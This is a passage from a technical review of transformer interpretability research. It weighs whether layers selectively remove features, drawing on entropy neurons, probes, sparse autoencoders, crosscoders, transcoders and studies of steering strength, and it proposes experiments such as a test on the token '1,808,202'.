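To test the role of normalisation, Baroni and colleagues removed it from GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the changing scale factor with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and retrained the models to work without it. Replacing the activity of any of the three strongest entropy neurons with its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

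That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53, down from 2.86. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the entropy neurons explains only part of this. The neurons' effect also weakened in a control model retrained with normalisation in place, so retraining itself had some influence.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that the effect isn't perfectly uniform. They gave models a false statement and then repeated its beginning, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer was copied from the statement ("Italy"), learned in training ("France"), or something else.

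They then replaced the activity of the entropy neurons with its average. In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had neither copied the statement nor come from learned knowledge switched to copying it, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons of the same size. Only 0.4% of the answers from learned knowledge switched, compared with 0.2% for the random sets. Llama-3-8B had the highest reported rate of switching to copying, at 6.2%. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the neurons' overall effect on answers was less distinct from that of random neurons.

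The models always chose the token with the highest score, and multiplying every score by the same factor can't change which one is highest. In models such as GPT-2, the final normalisation also adds a fixed bias after rescaling, so shrinking everything except that bias can occasionally change the order. Llama's normalisation has no such bias, so the neurons chosen in Llama-3-8B must also have small direct effects on individual scores. They mostly rescale all the scores, but they also tend to lower the scores of copied answers slightly.

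### Dilution without subtraction

What an earlier layer writes can also lose influence because later layers add more to the residual stream. In *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass* (2023), Heimersheim and Turner report that the stream's norm in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per layer. They suggest that normalisation makes it easier for a model to overshadow an old feature with larger new ones than to cancel it exactly.

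At that rate, a write that no later layer changes loses half its share of the normalised stream in about 16 layers. Over all 48 layers, the stream's norm grows roughly eightfold, so a write from the beginning ends with about an eighth of its original share.

The projection ratio distinguishes removal from dilution because it compares what remains of a write with the original write, not with the length of the stream. A write that is only diluted keeps a ratio of 1, but the ratio for L0H2 fell to 0.12. Dilution also can't explain the negative cosines between neighbouring layers, because new writes at right angles to an old one would dilute it just as well.

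Dilution affects all older writes equally, so it can't favour "million" over "hundred". A later layer could favour "million" by writing it again, but the selection would then come from the new write.

### The components compared

| Component | What triggers it | What it reduces | What it spares | Does the target depend on context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 in GPT-2 Small | A predicted word that is already in the text | The score of that word and related forms | Words not yet in the text, many function words | Yes, but right and wrong copies both qualify |
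| Layer-2 heads in GELU-4L | The output of L0H2 | About 90% of that output | Probably most other writes | Apparently not |
| Suppression neurons | Context, at least for some | The scores of a few tokens, if the neuron's activation is positive | Most other tokens | Possibly |
| Token-erasing neurons in OPT | A particular token or short sequence | Information about the current token | Other content | No, beyond the token or sequence itself |
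| Entropy neurons | Repeated text, among other things | Almost all scores, by a common factor | The order of the scores, almost always | Hardly, though the amount does |
| Growth of the stream | New writes in every layer | The relative size of every older write | The balance between older writes | No |

L10H7 comes closest to propose-and-reject, because the context determines which word it suppresses. It is unknown whether the head suppresses a given word more when that word is wrong. Researchers could test this on texts in which earlier layers predict a copied word, by comparing how much of the word's score the head removes when the word does come next and when it doesn't.

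Several of these components are also in the wrong place to explain the cancellation between neighbouring layers. That cancellation is strongest in the first two thirds of models such as Llama 3.1 8B and comes mostly from MLPs. L10H7 is an attention head near the end of its network, suppression neurons are most common in the last few layers, and the entropy neurons in these studies are all in the final layer. The OPT neurons are early enough, but their models are ungated and so have no counterpart to the closed gates that cause most of the damping in Llama.

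## Can probes and sparse features show what was removed?

Probes and sparse dictionaries can show that a feature is harder to find after a layer than before it. That doesn't prove the layer removed it, because a change in the rest of the stream, or in the dictionary, can also make a feature harder to find. Several studies have followed features from layer to layer, but they didn't record whether each feature was right or wrong in its context.

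### Accuracy before and after a layer

To see what layer 12 does to a feature that layer 11 writes, an experimenter can train one linear probe on the stream just before layer 12 and another on the stream just after it. Suppose layer 11 writes the feature with strength 1 at half of all tokens, and the rest of the stream adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 along the probe's direction. With a threshold of 0.5, the first probe is right at 97.7% of tokens. The table shows what retrained probes would find after layer 12.

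| What layer 12 does | Accuracy for this feature | Accuracy for other features in the write |
|---|---|---|
| Rescales the whole stream | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Shrinks layer 11's write to 80% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Deletes this feature everywhere | 50% | 97.7% |
| Deletes it at half the tokens where layer 11 wrote it | 74% | 97.7% |

Rescaling the whole stream multiplies the feature and the noise by the same factor, so a retrained probe only needs a new threshold. Shrinking what one earlier layer wrote leaves the noise unchanged, so all the features in that write become harder to read. If only one feature becomes harder to read, that suggests the later layer removed that feature.

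Average accuracy still can't distinguish selective removal from untargeted damping. The probe would also score the 74% in the last row if layer 12 cut the feature to 32% of its strength everywhere. The experimenter has to check which tokens the probe fails on. If layer 12 removes the feature at tokens where the feature is wrong, the probe will miss it mostly at those tokens.

The effect of removal on a probe's accuracy also depends on what the probe is trained to detect. The probes in the table detect whether layer 11 wrote the feature. A probe for whether the feature is correct could become more accurate after selective removal. If layer 11 wrote "million" at every "202", the strength of "million" would not show which numbers were really in the millions. If layer 12 then deleted "million" from the others, the strength would show this. But layer 12 could also improve the probe's accuracy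 by writing more "million" where it was correct, so better accuracy doesn't prove that anything was removed.

### Where probes mislead

Correlated features can hide a removal. A probe for "thousand" may learn to detect a single comma instead, and will then still work after layer 12 has deleted "thousand". The training texts therefore need to include cases in which one appears without the other.

Copies of the same information cause a similar problem. If layer 5 wrote the information in another direction, a retrained probe can still use that copy after layer 12 deletes what layer 11 wrote. Layer 12 may also write a new copy.

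Keeping the old probe avoids the switch to another copy, but it can make uniform damping look like removal. In the example above, halving the whole stream would lower the old probe's accuracy from 97.7% to about 75%, because its threshold would now be too high. An experimenter can avoid this error by measuring the feature's strength along a fixed direction and using a retrained probe only to check whether the information remains anywhere.

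Even a real loss may not matter, because the model may never have used the information.

### Token identity in Llama

The clearest probing evidence for erasure concerns token identity. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied how Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b combine several tokens into one word or name. At the last token of "Star Wars", for example, the model might still represent "Star" and "Wars" separately, or it might represent only the film.

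They trained five probes at each of 34 depths, from the embedding to the final output. The five probes predicted the current token, the three before it and the next one, each choosing from the whole vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7b or 128,000 in Llama-3-8b. The training data was a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

The researchers then tested the probes on factual statements that the models completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b). At the last token of a subject's name, the probes for the current and preceding tokens became much less accurate within the early layers. Other types of token did not show this sharp drop. The same pattern appeared at the ends of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles (80,606 cases for Llama-2-7b and 91,935 for Llama-3-8b). On ordinary text from the Pile, accuracy for the current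 and preceding tokens declined more gradually.

When the subject was a single token, the probes could still identify the token before it nearly 100% of the time. So the model seems to lose information about the preceding token only when that token is part of the same name. A layer that shrank everything equally would not produce this difference.

A more useful representation may have replaced "Wars" in "Star Wars", but "Wars" was not a wrong candidate, so this isn't yet a case of propose-and-reject. Feucht and colleagues score how strongly a sequence shows the effect by comparing layer 1 with layer 9, so one layer need not be undoing what the previous one wrote.

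The probe may also have gotten worse without the model subtracting anything. If early layers write facts about the film in directions that overlap with token identity, those facts add noise.

The last tokens of names may also store token identity differently, so that probes trained on all kinds of tokens can't decode it there. The researchers checked whether the probes were trained on too few names. First and middle tokens of names showed a much weaker drop, and the test sequences from names were about as rare in the training data as the others. These checks make rarity an unlikely cause, but a probe trained only on the last tokens of names would be a more direct test.

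A search of 500 Wikipedia articles for the sequences with the strongest erasure had mixed success in finding words. For Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the recovered sequences were multi-token words or names, but for Llama-3-8b only 5% were. Many of the others were longer phrases or fragments, so erasure isn't a reliable sign that a model treats a sequence as one word.

### Matching features across layers

SAEs can follow many features at once, but researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so feature 500 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 500 in the next. Before comparing layers, they have to match the features by direction or by when they are active.

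Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and computed the correlation between the activations of features in neighbouring layers, with 24,576 features per layer. They counted a feature as "passed through" if some feature in the next layer had a correlation of at least 0.95 with it, and as "disappeared" otherwise. One feature related to panic passed through from layer 0 to layer 5, but more than half of the features disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did in later layers.

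These figures don't show how often layers remove features. Most features in GPT-2 Small disappear by this measure, even though its neighbouring layers reinforce each other on average. An experimenter also chose the cutoff of 0.95 subjectively, by looking at pairs of features with automatically generated descriptions and judging whether they seemed to mean the same thing.

Correlation also misses uniform attenuation. If the next layer halved a feature everywhere, the correlation would still be 1. Selective removal does lower it. If a feature were active at 2% of tokens, equally strong at each, and the next layer deleted it at half of those, the correlation would fall to 0.70, and the feature would count as having disappeared. But the correlation also falls when a feature becomes more specific. Balcells and colleagues found a feature for "evidence" in general that was followed, two layers later,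 by one for evidence in court.

Matching features by direction gives a different impression. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) paired features one to one by comparing the weights of two SAEs, without running any text through the model. According to *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), that paper found that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged across layers. Balcells and colleagues also tried comparing directions but dropped the approach after unpromising early results.

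Laptev and colleagues worked mainly on Gemma 2 2B. For each feature active after a layer, they looked for the most similar feature in the residual stream before that layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output, and checked which matches were active at the same token. If only the match in the earlier stream was active, they treated the feature as carried over. If only the MLP match was active, they treated it as probably new. Up to about layer 5, many features had no active match. After layer 18, fewer features seemed to come from the MLP and more from the earlier stream.

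Researchers tested the matches by deleting the earlier feature and checking whether the later one switched off. Deleting the closest match worked much better than deleting a random one of the five closest, so similar directions indicate a causal link. But this method searches backwards from features that are present after the layer, so it would never start from a feature that the layer had completely removed. To find removed features, researchers would have to search forwards from those present before the layer.

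### Survival figures from 2026

Recent estimates of how well features survive vary widely, partly because the studies measure different things. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares the directions of features in layers 0 and 1 with random pairs of vectors. Features tied to a single token were 10.7 standard deviations more similar across the two layers than chance, compared with 4.0 for features with several meanings. Single-token features could still have changed between layers, because in a stream with 768 dimensions, a cosine of just 0.39 is 10.7 standard deviations from zero.

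The lowest figures come from Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells rather than language. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that only 2–3% of its features had a match in the neighbouring layer, and that 98.2% of first-layer features were present in no more than three layers. Later layers still contained biological information, in newly formed features. A feature can therefore disappear from the dictionaries while the information it represented remains.

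*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) deleted 120 features one at a time and found 52,116 clear effects on features in later layers. It calls 80.1% of these effects inhibitory, meaning that deleting the earlier feature weakened the later one, but most researchers would call that support. Only the other 19.9%, where the later feature became stronger, could reflect suppression. In the study's other three settings, that share was between 11% and 35%.

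### How a dictionary can imitate removal

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs five times with different random seeds. With standard training, the share of features that two SAEs had in common ranged from about 6% to 71%, depending on the model and layer. If only 6% of features recur between SAEs trained on the same layer, failing to find a feature's match in the next layer is very weak evidence that the network removed it.

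Features with similar directions can have different effects on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the vision model DINOv2, recommends reporting the share of matched pairs that also have the same effect on the output. That share rose between layers 6 and 11.

Some differences come from how finely a dictionary divides things up. In feature splitting, a broad feature in one dictionary becomes several narrow ones in another. In absorption, a narrow feature takes over part of a broad feature's work, so the broad one is silent in those cases. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) illustrates both with "pet", "cat" and "dog":

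| Dictionary size | Features it learns | Active on "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mixture of pet, cat and dog | The mixture |
| 2 | Pet and cat; pet and dog | Pet and cat |
| 3 | Pet; cat; dog | Pet and cat, as two features |

Suppose the dictionary for layer 11 is like the third row and the dictionary for layer 12 is like the second. "Pet" then has no counterpart in layer 12, where its closest match has a cosine of 0.71 and no feature is active on both animals. Layer 12 would seem to have removed "pet" even if the layer did nothing.

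Absorption is especially troublesome because it depends on context. A later layer's dictionary might have one feature for "thousand" and another for "last three digits of a seven-digit number". If the second absorbs the first, the "thousand" feature is inactive at the end of "1,808,202" but active at the end of "808,202", which is the same pattern selective removal would produce.

A feature that seems to have disappeared can also remain in the part of the stream that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much of the next layer's SAE error lay along the missing features. They found no sign of them, and suggest that the features may have split or merged. The check would miss a feature that the next SAE had rebuilt from several others, because it would be in the reconstruction, not the error. Measuring the whole stream, or the next layer's write,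 along the original direction avoids all these problems.

### One dictionary for several layers

Another way to avoid matching is to train one dictionary on several layers at once. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) does this with an ordinary SAE. A crosscoder goes further. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a crosscoder computes one set of feature activations from all the layers together and then reconstructs each layer with its own set of directions:

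```
stream at layer l  ≈  Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ⁽ˡ⁾
```

Here zⱼ, the activation of feature j, is the same for every layer, and dⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ gives that feature's direction and size at layer l. If the size falls sharply from one layer to the next, the feature is short-lived.

This drop is the same at every token because zⱼ cancels out when we compare two layers. So a single crosscoder feature can't last in one context and fade in another. To represent selective removal, the crosscoder would need two features for "thousand", one that lasts and one that fades. Researchers could look for such pairs and check whether the fading one is active mainly where "thousand" is wrong.

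According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the original crosscoder researchers found features that had a substantial size in most layers and whose directions drifted gradually from layer to layer. They thought several layers might build such a feature jointly, or one layer might form it and later ones amplify it.

How many layers a feature seems to last depends on the training method. *fmxcoders* (2026) argues that standard crosscoders fail to learn features that span several layers. Its alternative hides random layers during training, which penalises features that depend on a single layer. This would make features that really do persist easier to find, but it might also make the dictionary less likely to represent a candidate for removal that exists in only one layer. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains each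 layer's features to predict those of the next layer, which also does little to encourage the representation of a candidate that the next layer deletes.

Transcoders seem better suited to finding a subtraction because they model what an MLP writes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that a per-layer transcoder tends to learn a new version of the same feature in every layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. According to the review, the report that introduced circuit tracing includes an example where cross-layer features replace a seven-step chain of duplicates.

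Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one such feature could represent both a proposal and its later correction. But the feature's contribution to each later layer is a fixed multiple of its activation. If a "thousand" feature adds 1 unit at layer 11 and −0.3 at layer 12, the second contribution cancels 30% of the first wherever the feature is active, which is untargeted damping. To find rejection that depends on context, researchers should look for a second feature, such as "two commas so far", that is active at layer 12 and writes in the opposite direction to "thousand". Feature splitting could also make the two cases harder to tell apart, if the transcoder learned separate "thousand" features for numbers with one comma and with two.

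Dam and Gopalakrishnan add that a transcoder trained on a gated MLP also has to reproduce the MLP's general damping, so a feature that writes against what it reads may be part of that damping rather than a rejection of something specific. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are really single neurons, and that one neuron in Gemma 3 4B corresponds equally well to two transcoder features. Two features that look like separate mechanisms may therefore be the same one.

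Graphs made from cross-layer transcoders may also leave out features that the next layer has deleted. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), researchers kept only the features that together accounted for 80% of the effect on the final score. A deleted feature would have little effect on that score, so this step might discard it.

### Ablation graphs in GPT-2 Small

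A forum post, *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, comes closest to showing individual features being written and removed. Its author placed an SAE at the input to every layer, deleted one feature at a time and recorded how the features in the next layer changed. After each deletion, the author added the SAE's reconstruction error back to keep that error from disturbing the model. The graphs include only the strongest effects, and only where they link into longer chains.

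After "Copyright (C", GPT-2 Small gives a closing parenthesis a probability of 82.3%. The author found four chains of features at the last token. One seemed to represent being inside parentheses, two were about words beginning with C, and one was about acronyms. One of the C-word chains strongly supported two features in the last layer, and the acronym chain strongly suppressed them. This looks like competition between candidate continuations, and a C-word would be a poor continuation here.

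To check the labels, the author deleted each chain in a new text where its meaning should matter, and compared the result with deleting an arbitrary chain of the same length:

| Chain | Token predicted | Original probability | Change without the chain | Change without the arbitrary chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | ) | 42.2% | −42.2 points | −3.0 points |
| Acronyms | DI | 99.9% | −80.7 points | −1.5 points |
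| C-words, first chain | NET | 14.9% | −14.9 points | −14.8 points |
| C-words, second chain | NET | 14.9% | −14.9 points | −14.9 points |

The parentheses and acronym chains pass this test, but the C-word chains fail it because deleting arbitrary features hurt "NET" just as much. This weakens the example of competition, since one side of it may not represent C-words.

The author also reports that deleting everything except the chosen features ruined the model's output, and that deleting the chains in random web text had small, seemingly random effects where there should have been none.

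According to the post, the graphs show where a layer removes a feature. But a chain in a graph can also end because the next effect was slightly too weak to keep, or because the next SAE split the feature in two.

### A test on "1,808,202"

Researchers could test propose-and-reject directly on Patrawala and colleagues' example. The token "202" can end three numbers of different sizes, "202", "808,202" and "1,808,202". If "hundred", "thousand" and "million" stand for the size of the whole number, each is right for one of these numbers and wrong for the other two. The number of commas before the token determines which is right, so the right and wrong labels don't depend on what the next layer does.

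1. **Find the directions.** The researchers would learn the three directions from separate texts with spelled-out numbers, such as "two thousand" and "two million". They should not learn "thousand" by contrasting "808,202" with "1,808,202", because the resulting direction would be weak by construction wherever "thousand" is wrong. SAE features could serve as a second set, provided the researchers chose them before the test.
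2. **Check for proposals.** They would then measure whether the earlier layer writes "thousand" at the end of "1,808,202" at all. If it doesn't, that pair of layers has nothing to reject.
3. **Check the labels.** In "1,808,202, or about 1.8", the next word should be "million". Adding some "thousand" at "202" after the later layer should make "million" less likely. If it makes no difference, "thousand" isn't harmful there.
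4. **Measure the damping.** They would change each feature by the same amount in the later layer's input, in all three contexts, and record how much the layer writes against the change. They should hold the normalisation factor fixed and measure along the original direction, which avoids any need to match dictionaries.
5. **Repeat.** The same procedure would cover a few hundred other final tokens and several sentence patterns.

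The numbers below are invented to illustrate the pattern each hypothesis predicts. Each entry is the fraction of a feature that the later layer removes.

```
                      202    808,202    1,808,202
Uniform attenuation
  hundred             0.24     0.24        0.24
  thousand            0.24     0.24        0.24
  million             0.24     0.24        0.24

Untargeted damping
  hundred             0.10     0.10        0.10
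  thousand            0.40     0.40        0.40
  million             0.22     0.22        0.22

Selective removal
  hundred             0.00     0.36        0.36
  thousand            0.36     0.00        0.36
  million             0.36     0.36        0.00
```

The average over all nine cells is 0.24 under all three hypotheses, so it can't distinguish them. The average of the six wrong cells minus the average of the three right ones is more useful, because it is 0 under the first two hypotheses and 0.36 under selective removal. This difference stays at 0 if the layer simply damps "thousand" more than "million", or damps everything more in longer numbers, since each feature and each context contributes one right cell and two wrong ones.

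Two controls would show whether a difference could be due to chance. The first would replace the three features with random mixtures of the earlier layer's writes at unrelated tokens, which lie in roughly the same part of the stream. Uniform attenuation should damp these mixtures as much as the real features. Untargeted damping may affect the real features more or less than the mixtures, but by the same amount in all three contexts. The second control would shuffle which context counts as right for each final token and recalculate the difference many times. Only selective removal should make the real difference much larger than the shuffled ones.

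The researchers should also record co-writing and attention along each feature, in case the layer is selective only in what it adds.

A moderately sized experiment could detect even mild selection. Using 200 final tokens would give 600 measurements in right cells and 1,200 in wrong ones. If single measurements were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.015. The earlier estimate of mild selection was 35% damping for unfitting features and 24% for fitting ones, a difference of 0.11, or about seven times the standard error.

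The same test could show whether any selection is connected with the cancellation. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one with leaking gates and cancellation and one with neither. Running the test on these models would require adapting its numbers to the way Qwen splits them into tokens. If both versions damped wrong features more than right ones by the same margin, the model would be selecting features by some means other than cancellation, and cancellation would not be a sign of selection.

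## What does this change for feature dictionaries and steering?

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that propose-and-reject could help explain why descriptions of SAE features often fit the text poorly, why steering a model can require very strong interventions, and why transcoders outperform SAEs. They did not test any of these connections. Each observation has explanations that don't require a layer to reject features, though untargeted damping doesn't explain them well.

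### Features that seem irrelevant to the text

An SAE trained on the stream after layer 11 can't distinguish a lasting feature from one that layer 12 is about to remove. If layer 11 wrote "thousand" at the end of "1,808,202", the SAE's "thousand" feature would be active there, and anyone comparing the feature's description with the text would count the activation as a mistake. Patrawala and colleagues call such cases misfires. As support, they report that in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, a language model rated over half of the active features as irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text.

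The ratings don't show what the next layer did with those features. Anthropic also hasn't released the model's weights, so outside researchers can't check whether its neighbouring layers cancel each other's output.

The amounts are also hard to match. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer removes about an eighth of the previous write. If it removed only misfires, and removed them completely, misfires would make up an eighth of that write's squared length. If 26 of 50 active features were misfires, they would have to be only a little over a third as strong as the other 24. An SAE on the whole stream also picks up features from older writes, which have already passed through at least one more layer.

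A simpler explanation for vague weak activations may be that some features have a clear meaning only when they are strongly active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Shabalin and Piotrowski, finds this pattern for single neurons in Gemma 3 4B. On an automated test of interpretability, a neuron's strongest activations scored about as well as a transcoder feature's. When the test sampled the full range of activations, the neurons scored noticeably worse.

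The error may also be in the description rather than the activation. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons and transcoder features that detect it. The best neurons separated texts with the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly (a mean score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect). But the text that activated the neuron most strongly almost never had the phrase at the point of peak activation, whereas for transcoder features it did in 75.6% of cases. A neuron labelled with the phrase would therefore seem to misfire on much of the text that activates it, whatever the next layer does.

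SAEs trained from different random seeds learn many different features, so an active feature may come from the SAE's training rather than from the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs did no better than ordinary logistic regression on 113 classification tasks.

To test the link with rejection, researchers could take one SAE feature at a time and have judges rate whether its description fits the text at each token where it is active. They would then measure how much of the feature survives the next layer where the fit is good and where it is poor, comparing only activations of similar strength. Propose-and-reject predicts lower survival where the fit is poor. Under untargeted damping, or if the description is wrong, survival should be about the same in both cases.

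### Why steering can take so much strength

Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs, to make it more cheerful or less evasive, for example. With h as the stream, v as the direction and β as the strength, the change is:

```
h  →  h + βv
```

Patrawala and colleagues report that effective steering in Templeton and colleagues' study required values up to ten times a feature's highest observed value. They suggest that the added vector may have to exceed what the next layer can correct, because they found that the correction in Llama 3.1 8B starts to diminish when what the previous layer writes is amplified enough.

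This starts beyond 2× according to the paper's main text, but at α above 2 according to its appendix, which means beyond 3× because the next layer receives (1 + α) times the write. The appendix describes the experiment, so 3× is probably the intended figure. Some outliers didn't follow this pattern.

They measured a cosine, which can't go below −1, so their measure would level off even if the correction didn't. The table uses Dam and Gopalakrishnan's values for co-writing, attention and damping to show what the cosine would be if the response in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed exactly linear. It assumes the rest of the next layer's write stays the same length as the previous layer's original write.

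| Strength of the previous write | Next layer's write along it | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | −0.135 | −0.13 |
| 2× | −0.411 | −0.38 |
| 3× | −0.687 | −0.57 |
| 5× | −1.239 | −0.78 |
| 10× | −2.619 | −0.93 |

Each 1× step adds 0.276 to the amount subtracted, but the cosine changes by 0.25 from 1× to 2× and by only about 0.03 per step from 5× to 10×.

At high strengths, normalisation also weakens the MLP's subtraction per unit of the write. If the write is a fifth as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it, tripling the write makes the stream 14% longer, so normalisation shrinks each unit of the write to 87% of its usual size in the next block's input. At ten times the strength, each unit shrinks to 46%. If the gates didn't change, the MLP's subtraction per unit would shrink to the same percentages.

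Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove more generally, in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, that the combined response of all later layers stays bounded however strong the steering, because those layers receive only normalised input. A strong enough vector therefore always outweighs their correction, selective or not. At the extreme, the model's predictions depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt.

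### Damping affects natural features too

Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the next gated MLP cancels 15% to 46% of an average direction, depending on the model. Making up for one layer takes only 1.2 to 1.9 times the steering strength. Over several layers, the loss could be much larger. If eight layers each removed a quarter of what they read, a tenth of the steering vector would remain, and making up for the loss would take ten times the strength.

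Uniform damping by later layers can't explain why steering needs a strength above the feature's natural maximum. A feature active in ordinary text passes through the same layers and loses the same share. If it still influences the output, a steering vector of the same strength should too. Something must therefore affect the added feature differently from the natural one.

Selective removal would make a feature less effective when steering adds it than when it occurs in natural text, because steering usually adds a feature where the text gives no reason for it. This makes steering a more promising place to look for propose-and-reject than the SAE ratings. But natural text also has advantages unrelated to removal: other features and tokens support the same concept, later layers may write more of it, and the prompt may make the concept likely before the feature has any effect.

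The amount of steering a concept needs could depend heavily on the prompt, even if no layer counteracts the steering. Suppose that each unit of steering adds 1 to the log-odds of a concept that starts with a probability of 0.1%. Three units raise the probability to 2%, seven to 52% and ten to 96%. If the prompt had already raised the starting probability to 10%, about 2.3 units would be enough to reach 52%.

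Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a similar S-shaped curve for a simplified model with no layers after the point of steering. They tested their predictions on eleven language models, where the share of responses showing the concept mostly followed such a curve. Stronger steering may be needed to produce a behaviour, but they also found that steering always made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, by an amount that at first grows with the square of the strength.

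### What recent steering studies measure

Raw steering strengths are hard to compare between studies because residual stream activations vary in length between layers and models. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that Llama-8B needed coefficients of 5 to 25, much lower than Qwen-7B's, and suggests that Qwen's longer activations are one reason. The features it studied also became stronger with depth, roughly in proportion to the activations, so later layers needed larger coefficients.

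Some studies therefore report steering strength relative to the length of the residual stream. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the added vector's length as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the current activation's length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) divides the added vector's length by the typical length of the stream at that layer. Steering at ten times a feature's maximum activation may be a modest change on such a scale. If the maximum is 3% of the stream's length, the added vector is 30% of it.

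*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) first searches coefficients from 1 to 5 and keeps only settings where the text stays coherent. This shows that steering doesn't always need a large multiplier, but it doesn't contradict the tenfold figure, because these coefficients multiply a different kind of vector.

Two studies deal more directly with what later layers do to an added vector. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds vectors at several successive layers and claims that this keeps later layers from compensating for the change. Better results wouldn't prove that claim, because steering at more layers also adds more in total. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined why trained steering vectors worked less well at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B than at layer 25. Moving the vector past layer 25's input normalisation closed the gap, so the obstacle in this case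 was normalisation rather than a layer writing in the opposite direction.

Researchers could measure how much the correction weakens steering by adding back whatever later layers subtract along the steering direction, while holding the normalisation factor fixed. If much weaker steering then produced the same behaviour, the subtraction would be an important reason why steering needs high strengths. They could test whether the subtraction is selective by adding the same vector to prompts where the concept fits and prompts where it doesn't, then comparing how much the later layers remove.

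Patrawala and colleagues also propose using the Jacobian to find directions that the next layer doesn't correct, then steering along them. Every gated model that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined has directions that its MLPs amplify. But an uncorrected direction is useful only if steering along it produces the desired behaviour. The Jacobian also changes from token to token, whereas steering commonly adds the same vector at every token of the prompt.

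### Why transcoders might do better than SAEs

Patrawala and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose in which per-layer transcoders reconstructed activations more faithfully than SAEs and had more interpretable features. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that cancellation could partly explain these results. A transcoder has access to the MLP's input, so it can represent a correction as a response to that input, whereas an SAE can represent only the result.

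Shabalin and Piotrowski, however, examined 13 openly released transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many features were close copies of a single MLP neuron. The input and output weights of these features both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with the neuron's. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such copies made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all activations. In Gemma 3 4B, a copy was active about a third as often as its neuron, so the transcoder seems to keep the neuron's stronger activations and drop many of the weaker ones.

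If the strong activations of neurons are already easy to interpret, a transcoder could score well by copying them, without representing any corrections. This explanation fits later layers best, because the copies are rare in early layers and become common only about halfway through the network. The cancellation, however, is strongest in the first two thirds.

A correction is a response to a change in the input, so a transcoder that represents corrections well should have a Jacobian similar to the MLP's. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B, treating each as one long vector, and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 at layer 22. The features that copy neurons reached the same value on their own, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. So the features that don't copy neurons hardly match how the MLP responds, although a transcoder could in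 principle represent a correction as a response to input.

The features that aren't neuron copies also depend more on the random seed. When the researchers trained two transcoders from different seeds, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron copies. In one training setup, the features that weren't copies had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting weights, so many of them still pointed partly in their starting direction after training.

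Another of their experiments may be relevant to the general damping, most of which comes from closed gates. When they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B, the error in the MLP's output was larger than if they had always predicted its average. After they trained a linear map to adjust the result, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, but the MLP's output was still less accurate. Adding more terms, including a learned linear connection from the layer's input, reduced the output error but didn't improve the predictions.

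Such a connection could represent a layer that subtracts a fixed fraction of its input. Some of the transcoders' improvement in reconstruction may therefore come from capturing general damping, though Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test this.

Patrawala and colleagues expect cross-layer transcoders to have a further advantage, but preliminary results from Shabalin and Piotrowski are less encouraging. In two such transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (correlations of −0.59 to −0.93). Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the connections to later layers may not match what the original model computes.

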